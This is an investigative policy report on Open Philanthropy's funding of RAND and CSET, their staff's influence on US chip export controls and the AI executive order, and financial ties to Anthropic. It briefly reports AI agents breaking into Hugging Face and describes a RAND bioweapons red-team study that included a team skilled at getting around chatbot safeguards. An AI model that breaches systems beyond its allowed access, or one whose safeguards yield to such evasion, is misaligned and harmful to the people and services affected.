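CSET's researchers were much more cautious about restricting the chips themselves. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) called AI chips "not yet a promising target". He reasoned that a country that can't buy chips will make its own if it can still buy the chipmaking machines. His example was Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. When the United States stopped Intel from supplying its processors, China substituted its own, and the supercomputer was the world's fastest for two years. Intel lost the income, and Chinese chip designers gained money and experience. Flynn thanked Matheny for his comments on the paper.

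*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn 2020) estimated that the equipment plan would cut China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent, or from 3 to 0.2 per cent if more advanced chips counted for more. The paper still recommended that democracies sell China chips for peaceful commercial use and refuse only the military and the surveillance services. China would stay dependent on imports, and its suppliers could use that dependence as leverage.

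In January 2021, the month Biden took office, Khan was still advising the United States and its allies to refuse export licences by default for advanced chipmaking equipment, materials and some software, but to "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses" (Khan 2021, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*). He opposed unilateral controls where China could turn to other suppliers. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* explains that without coordination, American companies might lose business while China bought similar products elsewhere.

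### How the October 2022 limits came about

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips and the equipment for making advanced ones, and said it would normally refuse licences. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the restrictions also covered software and components. Nvidia could no longer sell China its two best AI chips, the A100 and the H100.

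The rule followed CSET's advice fairly closely on equipment but was much stricter on chips. Flynn's objection had less force once officials restricted equipment and chips together, but Khan and Flynn had wanted ordinary commercial chip sales to continue even with the equipment controls in place. The administration also acted before its allies Japan and the Netherlands, which did not agree to follow until the end of January 2023.

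The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) gives the fullest account of who made the rule, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS told its reporters that CSET and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence were the two most influential institutions outside government on the policy. His assessment strongly supports the view that CSET mattered, though the two overlapped, since Matheny sat on the commission while running CSET. The commission recommended export controls on China in its 2021 report to Congress. Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission, also joined the administration.

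During the presidential transition, before Matheny arrived in March, the incoming officials already had instructions to work on equipment controls. With support from Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, they turned their ideas into a plan. According to The Wire China, the restrictions on AI chips were an extension of that plan, which fits the priority CSET's papers had given to equipment. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, so Matheny was in the White House for the main decisions, although he had left by October.

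Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy. He had to get the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to cooperate. A former Commerce official said that Chhabra had known exactly what he was doing from his first day, and that the team had stretched existing law "as far as it could go". The Examiner, citing Semafor, describes Buchanan in similar terms, and *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) describes Sullivan that way. It is therefore hard to say how much of the rule came from any one of the three.

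Biden and Sullivan had their own views. Biden told his team to "use a scalpel" and keep the controls narrow, but to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China in general. Three weeks before the rule came out, Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible". China's military exercises around Taiwan that August, after Nancy Pelosi's visit, also made officials feel they had to move quickly.

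Much of the legal groundwork for Biden's chip controls dated from Trump's first term. Trump's administration restricted sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, and pressed the Dutch to stop ASML from selling China its most advanced machines. In 2020 it also used the foreign direct product rule, which lets the United States control goods made abroad with American technology, to stop a Taiwanese manufacturer from supplying Huawei. Biden's officials applied the same rule to chips for China. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Estevez, who ran the Commerce bureau responsible for the controls, calls the policy "a continuity of action" between the two administrations. A former defence acquisition official, he explains the limits as a way to ensure that American forces always have better equipment than an opponent.

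Thomas Krueger, another official who worked on export controls, was at the National Security Council from 2020 to 2022, under Presidents Trump and Biden. According to Just Security's *Thomas Krueger*, he helped form policy on exports of AI and semiconductor technology.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly concluded, from interviews with 33 former Biden officials, that the administration built on earlier efforts and made them more systematic. Both accounts rely heavily on people who took part. Carnegie's researchers acknowledged that some of their interviewees may have exaggerated their own importance, and The Wire China's interviewees could have done the same. But officials who want credit for a policy would be more likely to play down a think tank's contribution than to invent one.

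Many people supported the limits without needing CSET's encouragement. Republicans in Congress welcomed them and asked for more. 3D InCites' *Revamping U.S. Export Controls to Benefit the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) describes an event where Michael McCaul, a senior House Republican, warned about China building its own chip supply chain. Rasser, a CNAS expert, argued there, much as Flynn had, that restricting chips would push China to make its own and that it would be better to restrict equipment. So by early 2021 the equipment plan was circulating well beyond CSET.

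The main opponents were companies that sold to China. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, the three largest American makers of chip equipment, hired a prominent lobbyist and repeatedly wrote to Congress and the agencies. Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall just below the limits, until Commerce tightened them in October 2023. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 per cent in 2022 to 13 per cent in 2024. Other companies may have stood to gain from the policy, but some of the richest firms in the industry opposed it and failed to stop it.

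### The separate rule of January 2025

The Examiner's article conflates two policies. Trump cancelled the AI diffusion rule, which Biden's Commerce Department issued in January 2025, in the administration's last days. He did not cancel the limits on chip sales to China. But the article describes Buchanan's work on those limits, mentions that Anthropic urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep export controls, and then reports that the administration "rescinded the rule restricting chip exports". A reader would naturally conclude that the rule was the one limiting sales to China.

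The diffusion rule imposed a complex set of licensing requirements on AI chips going to every country except 18 of America's closest allies, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025). Officials wanted to stop China from getting chips through third countries. Nvidia publicly attacked the rule, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that it blocked legitimate sales. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it had rescinded the rule. Estevez maintains that the rule is still on the books and that the administration only decided not to enforce it, but the effect for exporters is much the same. As of July, the administration had not decided whether to replace it, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*.

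Buchanan was the White House's special adviser on AI while Commerce was preparing the diffusion rule, so he may well have worked on it. But Semafor and the Examiner credit him with work on the limits on China, which outlasted Biden's presidency. Fortune reported in February 2025 that Trump's officials wanted to toughen those limits, in some cases by adopting ideas that the more hawkish members of Biden's team had failed to get approved. The administration later loosened the limits for particular products but has not abolished them. It let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip that Estevez says was several times better than Biden's rules allowed.

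### Did the donor shape these advisers or choose them?

If Open Philanthropy had shaped what CSET's people thought, their policy in office should have reflected its concerns, but it is hard to see that their chip policy did. The funder had worried in 2019 about a race for technological superiority, and three years later its former grantees were carrying out a policy whose stated aim was the largest possible lead. A donor afraid of an arms race might still have liked the limits on chip exports, on the theory that a country with a comfortable lead can be more careful. But that theory could justify almost any policy that slows China down, and Open Philanthropy took no position on chip exports in its note on the founding grant.

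While Open Philanthropy was paying for his research at CSET, Khan argued for continued commercial chip sales. He then went to work for Sullivan and helped design a rule that stopped the most important of those sales. By 2025 he was defending the rule, telling The Wire China that unlimited sales of even a weakened version of Nvidia's next chip would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy". He may have changed his mind as AI advanced, or more senior officials may have wanted a tougher rule than he did. Either way, working in government seems to have moved him further from his published position than CSET's funding did.

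The alternative explanation is that Open Philanthropy backed people who already held these views. That fits Matheny well, because by 2019 he had run a research agency for the intelligence services, and Open Philanthropy wrote that year that he was "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies". The explanation fits Buchanan less clearly. He says he has cared about American leadership in AI all his life, and that may be true, but his research before CSET was on cybersecurity and statecraft.

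CSET's *Saif Khan* records that Khan spent a decade as an intellectual property lawyer before joining CSET, where he wrote his papers on chip exports. Open Philanthropy could have made a difference without influencing his conclusions, because its money paid for the job in which he became an expert. Matheny, with his record in government, would probably have had a senior post under Biden even if CSET had never existed, but Khan very possibly would not have.

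CSET's former staff probably had the most effect on which machines and chips were restricted, and on how soon the rule was ready. Some version of the equipment controls was likely without them, because the case for controls was already strong in both parties and officials had the legal tools from Trump's first term. The technical choices were harder, and few people in government knew enough to make them. After Trump closed the National Security Council's technology directorate in 2025, a former official compared the result to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists".

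## Did the funder or its grantees stand to gain financially?

Moskovitz and Tuna had a financial interest in AI while they were funding work at RAND and CSET. They owned part of Anthropic from 2021 until early 2025, when they gave the shares to a nonprofit. No evidence has emerged that RAND or CSET owned shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. The two people at RAND whom Cruz named, Jason Matheny and Tasha McCauley, held positions that gave them a say in an AI company but no share of its profits. The AI executive order was also unlikely to enrich Anthropic, since its main requirements applied to Anthropic and the few companies like it.

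| Tie | Dates | Nature | Chance of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI | 2017 to 2020 | $30 million grant to a nonprofit | None |
| Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, at OpenAI | 2017 to 2021 | Board seat | None from the seat, but his wife co-founded Anthropic |
| Moskovitz and Tuna, in Anthropic | 2021 to early 2025 | Shares | Yes |
| Helen Toner of CSET, at OpenAI | 2021 to November 2023 | Board seat | None |
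| Tasha McCauley of RAND, at OpenAI | Until November 2023 | Board seat | None |
| Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, at Anthropic | Until May 2024 | Board seat | Not known |
| Matheny, at Anthropic | September to December 2023 | Trusteeship | None |

### The grant and the board seats at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, which was then purely a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy received no shares. The grant did give its executive director, Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, not the money. It thought that if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on risk.

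Critics later accused Open Philanthropy of doing something close to this in Washington, though here it announced the plan on its website. One commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, disputed that OpenAI had sold the seat. According to the commenter, Sam Altman was inviting a like-minded funder to join in and would not have minded a refusal. The discussion also includes a warning that it is hard to tell what any one director changed.

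Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the company became more commercial, so by 2023 he had little reason to favour it.

The same 2017 note disclosed personal ties that now look more important than the grant. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Paul Christiano and her brother Dario, both OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy. The Amodeis left OpenAI to found Anthropic, where Dario is chief executive and Daniela is president. Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board until 2021 and has since joined Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) reported. From 2021 to 2023 he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, whose grantees wanted the government to regulate the company his wife had co-founded. His household's interest in Anthropic was much more direct than anything critics found at RAND.

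While they sat on OpenAI's board, McCauley was an adjunct senior management scientist at RAND and Toner was at CSET. OpenAI's outside directors held no equity in the company. Both women were on the board that dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, eighteen days after Biden signed the order. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Altman returned within four days, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that the reasons for the dismissal are still contested. Whatever the reasons, directors who mainly wanted OpenAI to make money would hardly have taken that risk with the company. McCauley's two posts still created a conflict of duties, though not of financial interests, because a RAND colleague was advising on rules for the company she helped to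 govern.

### The shares in Anthropic

Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, according to the Washington Examiner. Unlike a grant, shares make their owner richer if the company's value rises. Moskovitz was also a board observer, who can attend meetings but not vote. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report in which he explains, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing."

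The dates partly support him. Open Philanthropy had been funding AI safety since 2015 and CSET since 2019, before Anthropic existed, so the shares can't explain why it took up the subject. But CSET's August 2021 renewal and all the large gifts to RAND came after the investment.

The amounts also make profit an unlikely motive. In spring 2023, when Open Philanthropy made its first large gift to RAND, investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion. Based on later estimates, the couple's stake was probably worth less than $100 million at the time. Good Ventures paid RAND and CSET about $45 million that year. Spending that much on think tanks to raise the value of such a stake would have been a very bad investment, especially for people who had already promised to give away most of their fortune. This does not rule out a subtler bias, since people who have backed a company because they think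 it is the responsible one may well find its view of regulation persuasive.

Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board deserved more attention than it got. He investigated the CSET grant, recommended several of the gifts to RAND, and published the list of policy ideas that Alstott's proposals resemble. He was also a director of Anthropic in 2023, so he owed a legal duty of loyalty to a developer of advanced AI while he was choosing which experts on AI regulation to fund. He stepped down in May 2024 to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted under Stein-Perlman (2024), *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. One commenter there had a "weak impression" that Open Philanthropy had the right to fill the seat. Cruz did not mention Muehlhauser or Karnofsky when he described RAND's connections to AI companies, although both were more closely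 connected to the funding than McCauley was.

### Matheny's trusteeship

Matheny was one of the first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to stop the company from putting profit ahead of its mission. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and eventually a majority of them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". That means they have no stake in the company's profits, but they might still receive a fee, so "unpaid" may be too strong.

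Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, and several had ties to Open Philanthropy or to groups close to it. Christiano was Open Philanthropy's technical adviser, Neil Buddy Shah had worked at GiveWell, and Zach Robinson ran an effective altruist organisation.

In a September 2024 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz told Matheny that "you are one of five members" of the trust. Matheny had left nine months earlier, in December 2023, according to Anthropic's note on its trustees, which a commenter copied into the discussion of Stein-Perlman's post. Anthropic said he left "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. Cruz's footnote cites Anthropic's original announcement from September 2023, so his staff apparently didn't look for later changes. A news article in spring 2024 also named Matheny as a trustee without mentioning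 that he had left, and at least one close observer of Anthropic briefly concluded that he was still there.

The error matters less than it might seem, because Matheny was a trustee when Biden signed the order. Anthropic had announced his appointment by then, and RAND was advising the White House on rules that would cover Anthropic. If the trusteeship could conflict with RAND's policy work in December, it could also have done so in October. He left the same month the press reported RAND's part in the order, though Anthropic did not link his departure to the reports.

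He probably could not have done much for the company as a trustee. The first director the trust is known to have chosen, Jay Kreps, joined the board in May 2024. Stein-Perlman argued that the trust might be powerless anyway, because a large enough majority of stockholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic had not published the size of that majority. The trust's formal purpose also limits the conflict, since trustees are supposed to weigh the public's interests against those of stockholders, and wanting strict safety rules for Anthropic would have been consistent with that duty.

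The trust has become more important since Matheny left. Under Anthropic's November 2026 IPO, the trust can appoint a majority of directors, while the founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. One of the trust's three current members is Richard Fontaine, who runs CNAS, another think tank that has received grants from Open Philanthropy.

### Would the order have protected large companies?

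Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. A large company can do this by supporting rules that are expensive to follow. It can hire lawyers and testers, while a smaller rival may have to give up, so the large company gains even though its own costs rise. Cruz made this argument about the order, writing that it would discourage innovation and "protect powerful and established AI companies".

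The usual reply is that a rule can exempt small firms by applying only above a certain amount of computing power. The cost of reaching the order's threshold of 10^26 operations shows roughly which firms it would have covered. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in real training, so a run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 to $3 an hour, a single model would cost between $140 million and $210 million. Any company that can pay this can also afford the reports the order required. The price of computing was already keeping small firms out of this market, and the order added very little to the cost of entering it.

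The reply is weaker for biology. The order's threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower, so the same arithmetic gives a cost of $140,000 to $210,000, which a start-up or a well-funded university laboratory could afford. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up, used about ten times the threshold amount of computing to train the protein model it released in 2024, so the order did reach some small developers. But they weren't competing with OpenAI or Anthropic, so burdening them would not have helped either company.

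If the order favoured any of the largest developers, it favoured Google and Microsoft over Anthropic, which then had little revenue. Reporting costs about the same for every company, so it burdens the richest least. The order also let rivals such as Meta keep giving their models away, which a company seeking protection from competition would probably have wanted to stop.

The capture argument works better against some of RAND staff's proposals. Matheny had suggested that anyone with more than 1,000 AI chips should report them. At around $30,000 a chip, that is $30 million of hardware, which a number of start-ups had. Alstott wanted independent assessors to review the largest models before and during training, and waiting for approval can cost a developer far more than filing a report. Congress could also have lowered the threshold of a licensing law. Even a fixed threshold covers more companies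 every year, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Biden's order allowed the Commerce Department to revise its threshold, but Trump cancelled the order before the widening coverage became a problem.

Critics complain that talk of extinction distracts officials from privacy or copyright rules, which could cost AI companies a lot, and a computing threshold does not address that complaint. The order's drafters did address present harms, but they might have written those sections more strongly with different advisers.

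Anthropic may also profit from supporting regulation without harming competitors in the way Cruz described. Responding to attacks by Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, the technology newsletter Newcomer argued that the company's support for regulation helps it recruit and keep the best AI researchers. If so, Anthropic has a commercial reason to support safety rules even when they cost it money, which makes its support less selfless.

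### Where the Anthropic shares went

In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna gave away their Anthropic shares. The Examiner reported that the stake had grown to roughly $500 million and that it went to "his charity" to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The couple's spokesman, Mike Levine, told The New York Times that they had put the shares in a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from a sale, but he declined to name the nonprofit. It could be Good Ventures or an organisation that has nothing to do with Coefficient Giving's grants.

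The shares are now worth "billions", according to the same account, which gives no exact figure. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) puts its value at flotation at $1.5 trillion, about 24 times as much. A stake worth $500 million at the earlier price would therefore have a rough upper limit of $12 billion, which assumes that the nonprofit sold nothing and Anthropic issued no new shares. Anthropic has issued a great many, including those it sold to raise $81.3 billion in the flotation and another $26 billion in a private sale alongside it, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Something under $10 billion seems a reasonable guess, provided that the $500 million estimate was based on the March 2025 price.

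The transfer removes the private interest because the couple can't take the money back. But they held the shares throughout the period when RAND advised on the order and former CSET staff worked in the White House, so questions about their financial interest during those years remain.

Moving the Anthropic shares to the unnamed nonprofit may have turned a private interest into an institutional one. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 and expected to give about $2 billion in 2026. If the nonprofit pays for those grants, a stake of $8 billion would cover four years at the 2026 rate, and if Anthropic's share price halved, it would cover only two. People who care about malaria or AI safety could mind that as much as an investor minds losing money. But the nonprofit can sell the shares and invest in something else, and Moskovitz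 and Tuna have other wealth, so the budget depends only partly on Anthropic, and perhaps only temporarily.

New donors could create a more lasting dependence. Tuna wrote for Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that over $200 million of Coefficient's 2025 total came from donors other than her and her husband. Many future donors are likely to be people who became rich through Anthropic. All seven of its founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put those pledges at $37.8 billion when Anthropic was worth $380 billion. At $1.5 trillion they would be worth nearly $150 billion, before accounting for any shrinkage in the founders' share since then. Coefficient has given $7 billion so far, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy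 boom*, so even a small part of the pledged money would exceed its total giving. Smith calls Coefficient "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money.

In the same interview, Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he did not think Coefficient had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He pointed out that Coefficient shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation and funds work in many of the same areas. He also said he had basically no idea how much Anthropic's donors would give, because they are a collection of individuals. Even if all of this is true, Coefficient could still have a good reason not to offend Anthropic's donors.

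Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations." Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, shows how this problem might arise. Coefficient gave it $36 million in November 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI chose Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Redwood was therefore examining a failure at Anthropic's main rival while depending on a funder that hoped for gifts from Anthropic's staff. There is no sign that this affected Redwood's work, and OpenAI knew who funded Redwood when it chose the group.

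Berger defends the funding on the grounds that such groups would not exist without philanthropy, because governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. He added that regulators might later hire people trained with this money. That is a good reason to fund the groups, but it also makes the source of the money important. If Anthropic's shares pay for the training, the company's fortunes will affect how many future regulators there are and what they know.

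### The criticism in 2026

Conservative critics now concentrate on Anthropic. In April the Examiner argued that Matheny and Ben Buchanan, who both came from a centre funded by an Anthropic investor, had gone into government and pushed for policies that Anthropic supports. Its main example was the limits on chip sales to China, which do help Anthropic by holding back Chinese competitors. Tarun Chhabra, who did as much as anyone to bring the limits about, later went to work for the company. But Anthropic had not released a product when the limits came out in October 2022, and the letter that the Examiner cites as evidence of Anthropic's support dates from 2025, when the limits were already in place.

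By September the charge had widened to the groups that warn the public about AI. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that Anthropic's allies fund them. Readers should know who pays for such warnings. But funding them would be a strange way to help Anthropic, because they are about the kind of product it sells. On the day of the flotation, Moskovitz himself said that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". A critic could answer that he gives up nothing by saying so while the company carries on as before.

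On the left, Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which tracks conflicts of interest in government, questions whether safety advocates and their funders act on what they say they believe. He argues in *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2026) that people who really thought AI might kill everyone would accept solutions with serious side effects, as a cancer patient accepts chemotherapy, and would give up some of their other policy preferences to get them. This is a fair but inconclusive test of sincerity, because someone can believe in a danger and still think that a particular drastic measure would fail or make things worse. The test is harder to pass for a foundation with money in Anthropic shares, because the measures most likely to slow AI down would probably also shrink its budget.

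Some people who share the fear of catastrophe have reached a similar view. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists are too entangled with the AI industry and too willing to let AI take over from people, and that "humanists" should lead instead. Raji and Cruz had accused Open Philanthropy's grantees of wanting rules that would help AI companies, whereas Williams doubts that effective altruists can stop those companies.

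Others in the movement expect Anthropic's newly rich staff to give mostly to technical research and much less to political campaigns for limits on AI. Technical research can make a model safer to sell, whereas a successful campaign might stop the company from selling it, so a donor who still holds shares has a financial reason to prefer the research. The donor may also believe that research does more good, and it will often be impossible to tell which reason led to the grant.

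## How did the institutions answer, and does the evidence support them?

RAND and CSET both told their critics, in essence, that donors pay for research but do not decide what it finds. Their published work mostly supports them. RAND's main experiment on AI and biological weapons, a field in which Open Philanthropy was funding research, found that the chatbots of 2023 gave attackers no significant help. But critics also objected to the subjects RAND and CSET chose, the people they hired and the advice they gave officials in private. The safeguards at both institutions hardly cover any of this.

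### What each institution said

In a short public reply in December 2023, RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that RAND exists to conduct research "on critical topics of the day" and then share it with policymakers, DailyAI reported. RAND publications such as *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* give a fuller defence, stating that the findings rest on data and evidence and "therefore do not necessarily reflect" what clients, donors or supporters want. That inference is too strong. Good evidence makes it harder for a donor to dictate the answer, but the donor may still have picked the question.

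RAND also maintains that it does not advocate for specific policies or political outcomes. Yet in 2023 Matheny and Alstott each gave Congress a list of measures to adopt, and some of Alstott's would have changed how every large AI developer works. RAND presumably distinguishes between recommending a policy when asked and campaigning for it. The two do differ, but a senator would have had trouble telling them apart when a RAND scientist recommended independent reviews of AI models.

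Not everyone at RAND was comfortable with effective altruism. Marek Posard, a RAND sociologist, said publicly that the movement was not much help with AI policy, though he also thought RAND's structure made it hard for anyone to push an ideology there. Someone recorded the internal meeting at which Matheny acknowledged RAND's help with the executive order, and the recording reached the press. That suggests some discontent, but doesn't show what it was about. Hiday's remark defended RAND's practice of advising officials and did not address colleagues' worries about the movement.

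Before the controversy began, Schneider asked CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, how Open Philanthropy's concern with the far future affected the centre, in *CSET*, an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Murdick described a firewall, saying that the funder had no editorial control and did not review hires, and that CSET needed this separation to stay credible. But he also described what appears to be CSET's work with current decision-makers and its training of future ones as "very much under the directive of our funders". If that reading is right, the firewall protected the content of reports, but the funder had a say in the centre's broader mission. Schneider was not fully persuaded even about the reports, and replied that the dynamic is different when only one person writes the cheque.

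Open Philanthropy's best answer is that it let Matheny choose the studies at RAND. It also disclosed its gifts and published a long account of why it funded CSET. Open Philanthropy said that CSET's staff had reviewed that account before publication, so the account is reliable on the facts but is not an independent appraisal.

After the criticism, RAND continued to receive money that its president, Matheny, could spend as he chose. Open Philanthropy later gave it $6 million "to be spent at the discretion" of Matheny, and Good Ventures describes the $2.5 million gift of May 2025 in the same words.

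### How RAND and CSET protect their findings

According to RAND's *Research Integrity*, RAND trains staff to avoid conflicts of interest, screens projects for them and requires disclosure. Finished research then goes through quality assurance. RAND also promises to publish its findings openly and disclose who funded them.

The list of reviewers thanked in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) shows what the review involves. Three managers of the programme that ran the study oversaw the quality review. Three peer reviewers read the paper, and Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar at Georgetown, gave a separate detailed review. More senior managers then reviewed it again.

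This is more scrutiny than many academic papers get, but most of it came from people with ties to RAND. Of the four expert readers, one was on RAND's staff and two, including Hoffman, were RAND adjuncts. The exception was James Michael Gilmore, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon. The reviewers also missed an arithmetic error, though it doesn't affect the report's argument. The report gives the share of terrorist attacks that used a biological weapon, 36 out of 209,706, as 0.0001 per cent instead of 0.017 per cent.

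CSET follows Georgetown University's rules on financial conflicts and adds its own. Under CSET's *Funding Policy*, employees tell their managers about outside obligations, relationships and interests that overlap with their work. CSET records these in an internal register and reviews them regularly and whenever a new project begins. It can then add a disclosure to a report or take the person off the project.

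Those rules suit a case like Helen Toner's seat on OpenAI's board, where one employee has an outside tie, but not one where a donor pays for nearly the whole centre. Every researcher at CSET had the same interest in keeping Open Philanthropy's support, so replacing one with another on a project would not have helped.

### RAND's experiment on AI and biological attacks

RAND released the study in two parts, the first in October 2023, the month Biden signed the AI order. That part described the method and gave examples of troubling answers from chatbots, but not the results of the comparison. In December the House Science Committee complained about speculative claims on AI risk and linked to a RAND report on biological attacks, probably this one. RAND published the results in January 2024.

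So only the worrying half of the study appeared in time for the order. There is no sign that RAND held back the reassuring half. Participants were still questioning the chatbots in late September, and expert judges then had to score the plans.

The experiment tested whether a chatbot helps people plan an attack more than the internet alone does. Mouton and colleagues organised researchers from RAND and Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, into teams of three that played the attackers. Each team had seven weeks to work on one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe, and each member could spend at most 80 hours. The main comparison used twelve teams, three for each scenario. One of the three had only the internet, while the other two also had a chatbot, either model A or model B. RAND assigned the teams at random.

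Eight experts then judged the written plans, four on the biology and four on the operation. They scored each side from 1, for a plan that could not work at all, to 9, for a flawless one. They scored the plans separately, met for two days to argue about their differences, and scored them again. The study's main measure, viability, combined the two sides:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

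This formula gives a lopsided plan a lower score than a balanced one. A plan that scores 5 for biology and 1 for operations gets about 2.2, while one that scores 3 for both gets 3.

| What the teams could use | Teams | Average viability |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time. No team, with or without a chatbot, produced a plan that the judges considered satisfactory.

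The results of three extra teams suggested that the people on a team mattered more than whether they had a chatbot. Two teams that knew little about biology or chatbots came last and third from last of the fifteen, despite having a chatbot. The third, which was expert at getting around a chatbot's safeguards, came first with a score of 5.24. But its members got their best biological ideas from published research. Only four judges scored their plan, and they did so without the discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have moved the team out of first place.

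The study was too small to rule out modest help from chatbots. Its published scores imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. RAND's researchers acknowledged that they could have detected only a change of about one point or more. They also did not test models without safeguards or measure how close the models were to being useful. The result applies to chatbots from summer 2023, which are now very old.

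The study is still good evidence of RAND's independence. Jeff Alstott oversaw the research portfolio that included it, and the researchers thanked Matheny for emphasising the subject's importance. Both men had told Congress that AI could help people make biological weapons. RAND published the result even though it did not prove that danger. The researchers even noted that one team's experience was consistent with a remark by Deborah Raji, the critic of Open Philanthropy's grantees, that people can find such material on Google.

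The experiment is an imperfect test of RAND's independence, because the result did not threaten anyone's funding. A donor worried about catastrophes has good reason to want to know which ones are not imminent. The researchers also recommended larger experiments and continued monitoring. Christopher Mouton, who led the study, warned that future models might succeed where these had failed, according to DailyAI. RAND kept working on the subject, which was sensible given how fast the models were improving, and its website later carried *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024). The experiment shows that RAND was free to report an unwelcome answer, but it does not show that RAND would have studied this question so intensively without its donors.

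### CSET's choice of subjects

CSET's work ranges well beyond catastrophic risk. The Hoya mentions reports on military AI, robotics patents and "small data" (AI methods that don't need huge datasets). CSET also built a map of scientific research from about 240 million articles, which it sorted into clusters so that officials could see which fields were growing or attracting military money. Murdick told Schneider that few customers would pay for such a tool.

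Having a single donor seems to have made some of this easier. Schneider, who writes budget reports for a living, guessed that some CSET studies cost over $750,000, when $100,000 to $200,000 is common at other think tanks. He also said that a think tank with many donors has to persuade many people that an odd project is worth funding. Saif Khan got several years to study the machines that make computer chips, a subject Murdick said makes policymakers' eyes roll back in their heads. That research later became very useful to the Biden administration.

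The variety of CSET's subjects is weaker evidence of its independence than it looks, because Open Philanthropy funded CSET's launch so that it could give broad technical advice. Stronger evidence would be a CSET report that contradicted Open Philanthropy on something the funder cared about. Khan's chip papers come closest, because they could have added to the technological race that Open Philanthropy feared, but the funder had taken no position on chip exports. CSET also did a lot of work on skilled immigration, which Luke Muehlhauser was later unsure about expanding, but Murdick counted the supply of AI talent among the interests CSET shared with Open Philanthropy.

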